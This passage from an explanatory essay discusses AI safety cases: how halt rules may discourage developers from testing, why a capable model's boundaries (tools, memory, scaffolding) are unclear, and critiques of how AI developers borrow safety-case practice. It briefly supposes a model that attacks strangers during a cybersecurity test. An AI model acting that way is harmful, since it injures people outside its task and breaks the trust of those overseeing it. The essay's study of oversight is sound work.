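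According to the same essay, tying a halt to bad behaviour gives companies a reason not to look for it. If a company may have to stop work because its model attacks strangers during a cybersecurity test, it may run fewer such tests. The European rules create a milder version of this incentive, since a developer that investigates less will have less reason to believe that its justification is undermined. Requiring particular checks on a schedule would help, because companies could not then avoid bad news by choosing not to look.

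Another difficulty is that the boundaries of a highly capable model are unclear. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether "AI model" included the tools and memory around it. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolding or prompting may reveal more. A developer can't list all the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail, because it doesn't know everything the system can do. Developers usually respond by making the argument about a narrower system, as RobotCorp did with one coding agent in one configuration. The conditions the argument depends on are then easier to state, but each customer has to notice when they no longer hold, and many customers will have no safety engineers.

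Feakins and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from Westover's. They think AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case but too little of its established practice. OpenAI's guidelines have since added some of what they find missing, including continuing review and a plan for when the case fails. Both criticisms could be right, because a developer can keep careful track of its assumptions and still have no convincing argument that a dangerous model is safe. The procedures of older industries are also a better model for AI developers than those industries' everyday practice. According to the survey by de la Vara and colleagues, their engineers still do most of this review by hand, and most often before the system has gone into service.
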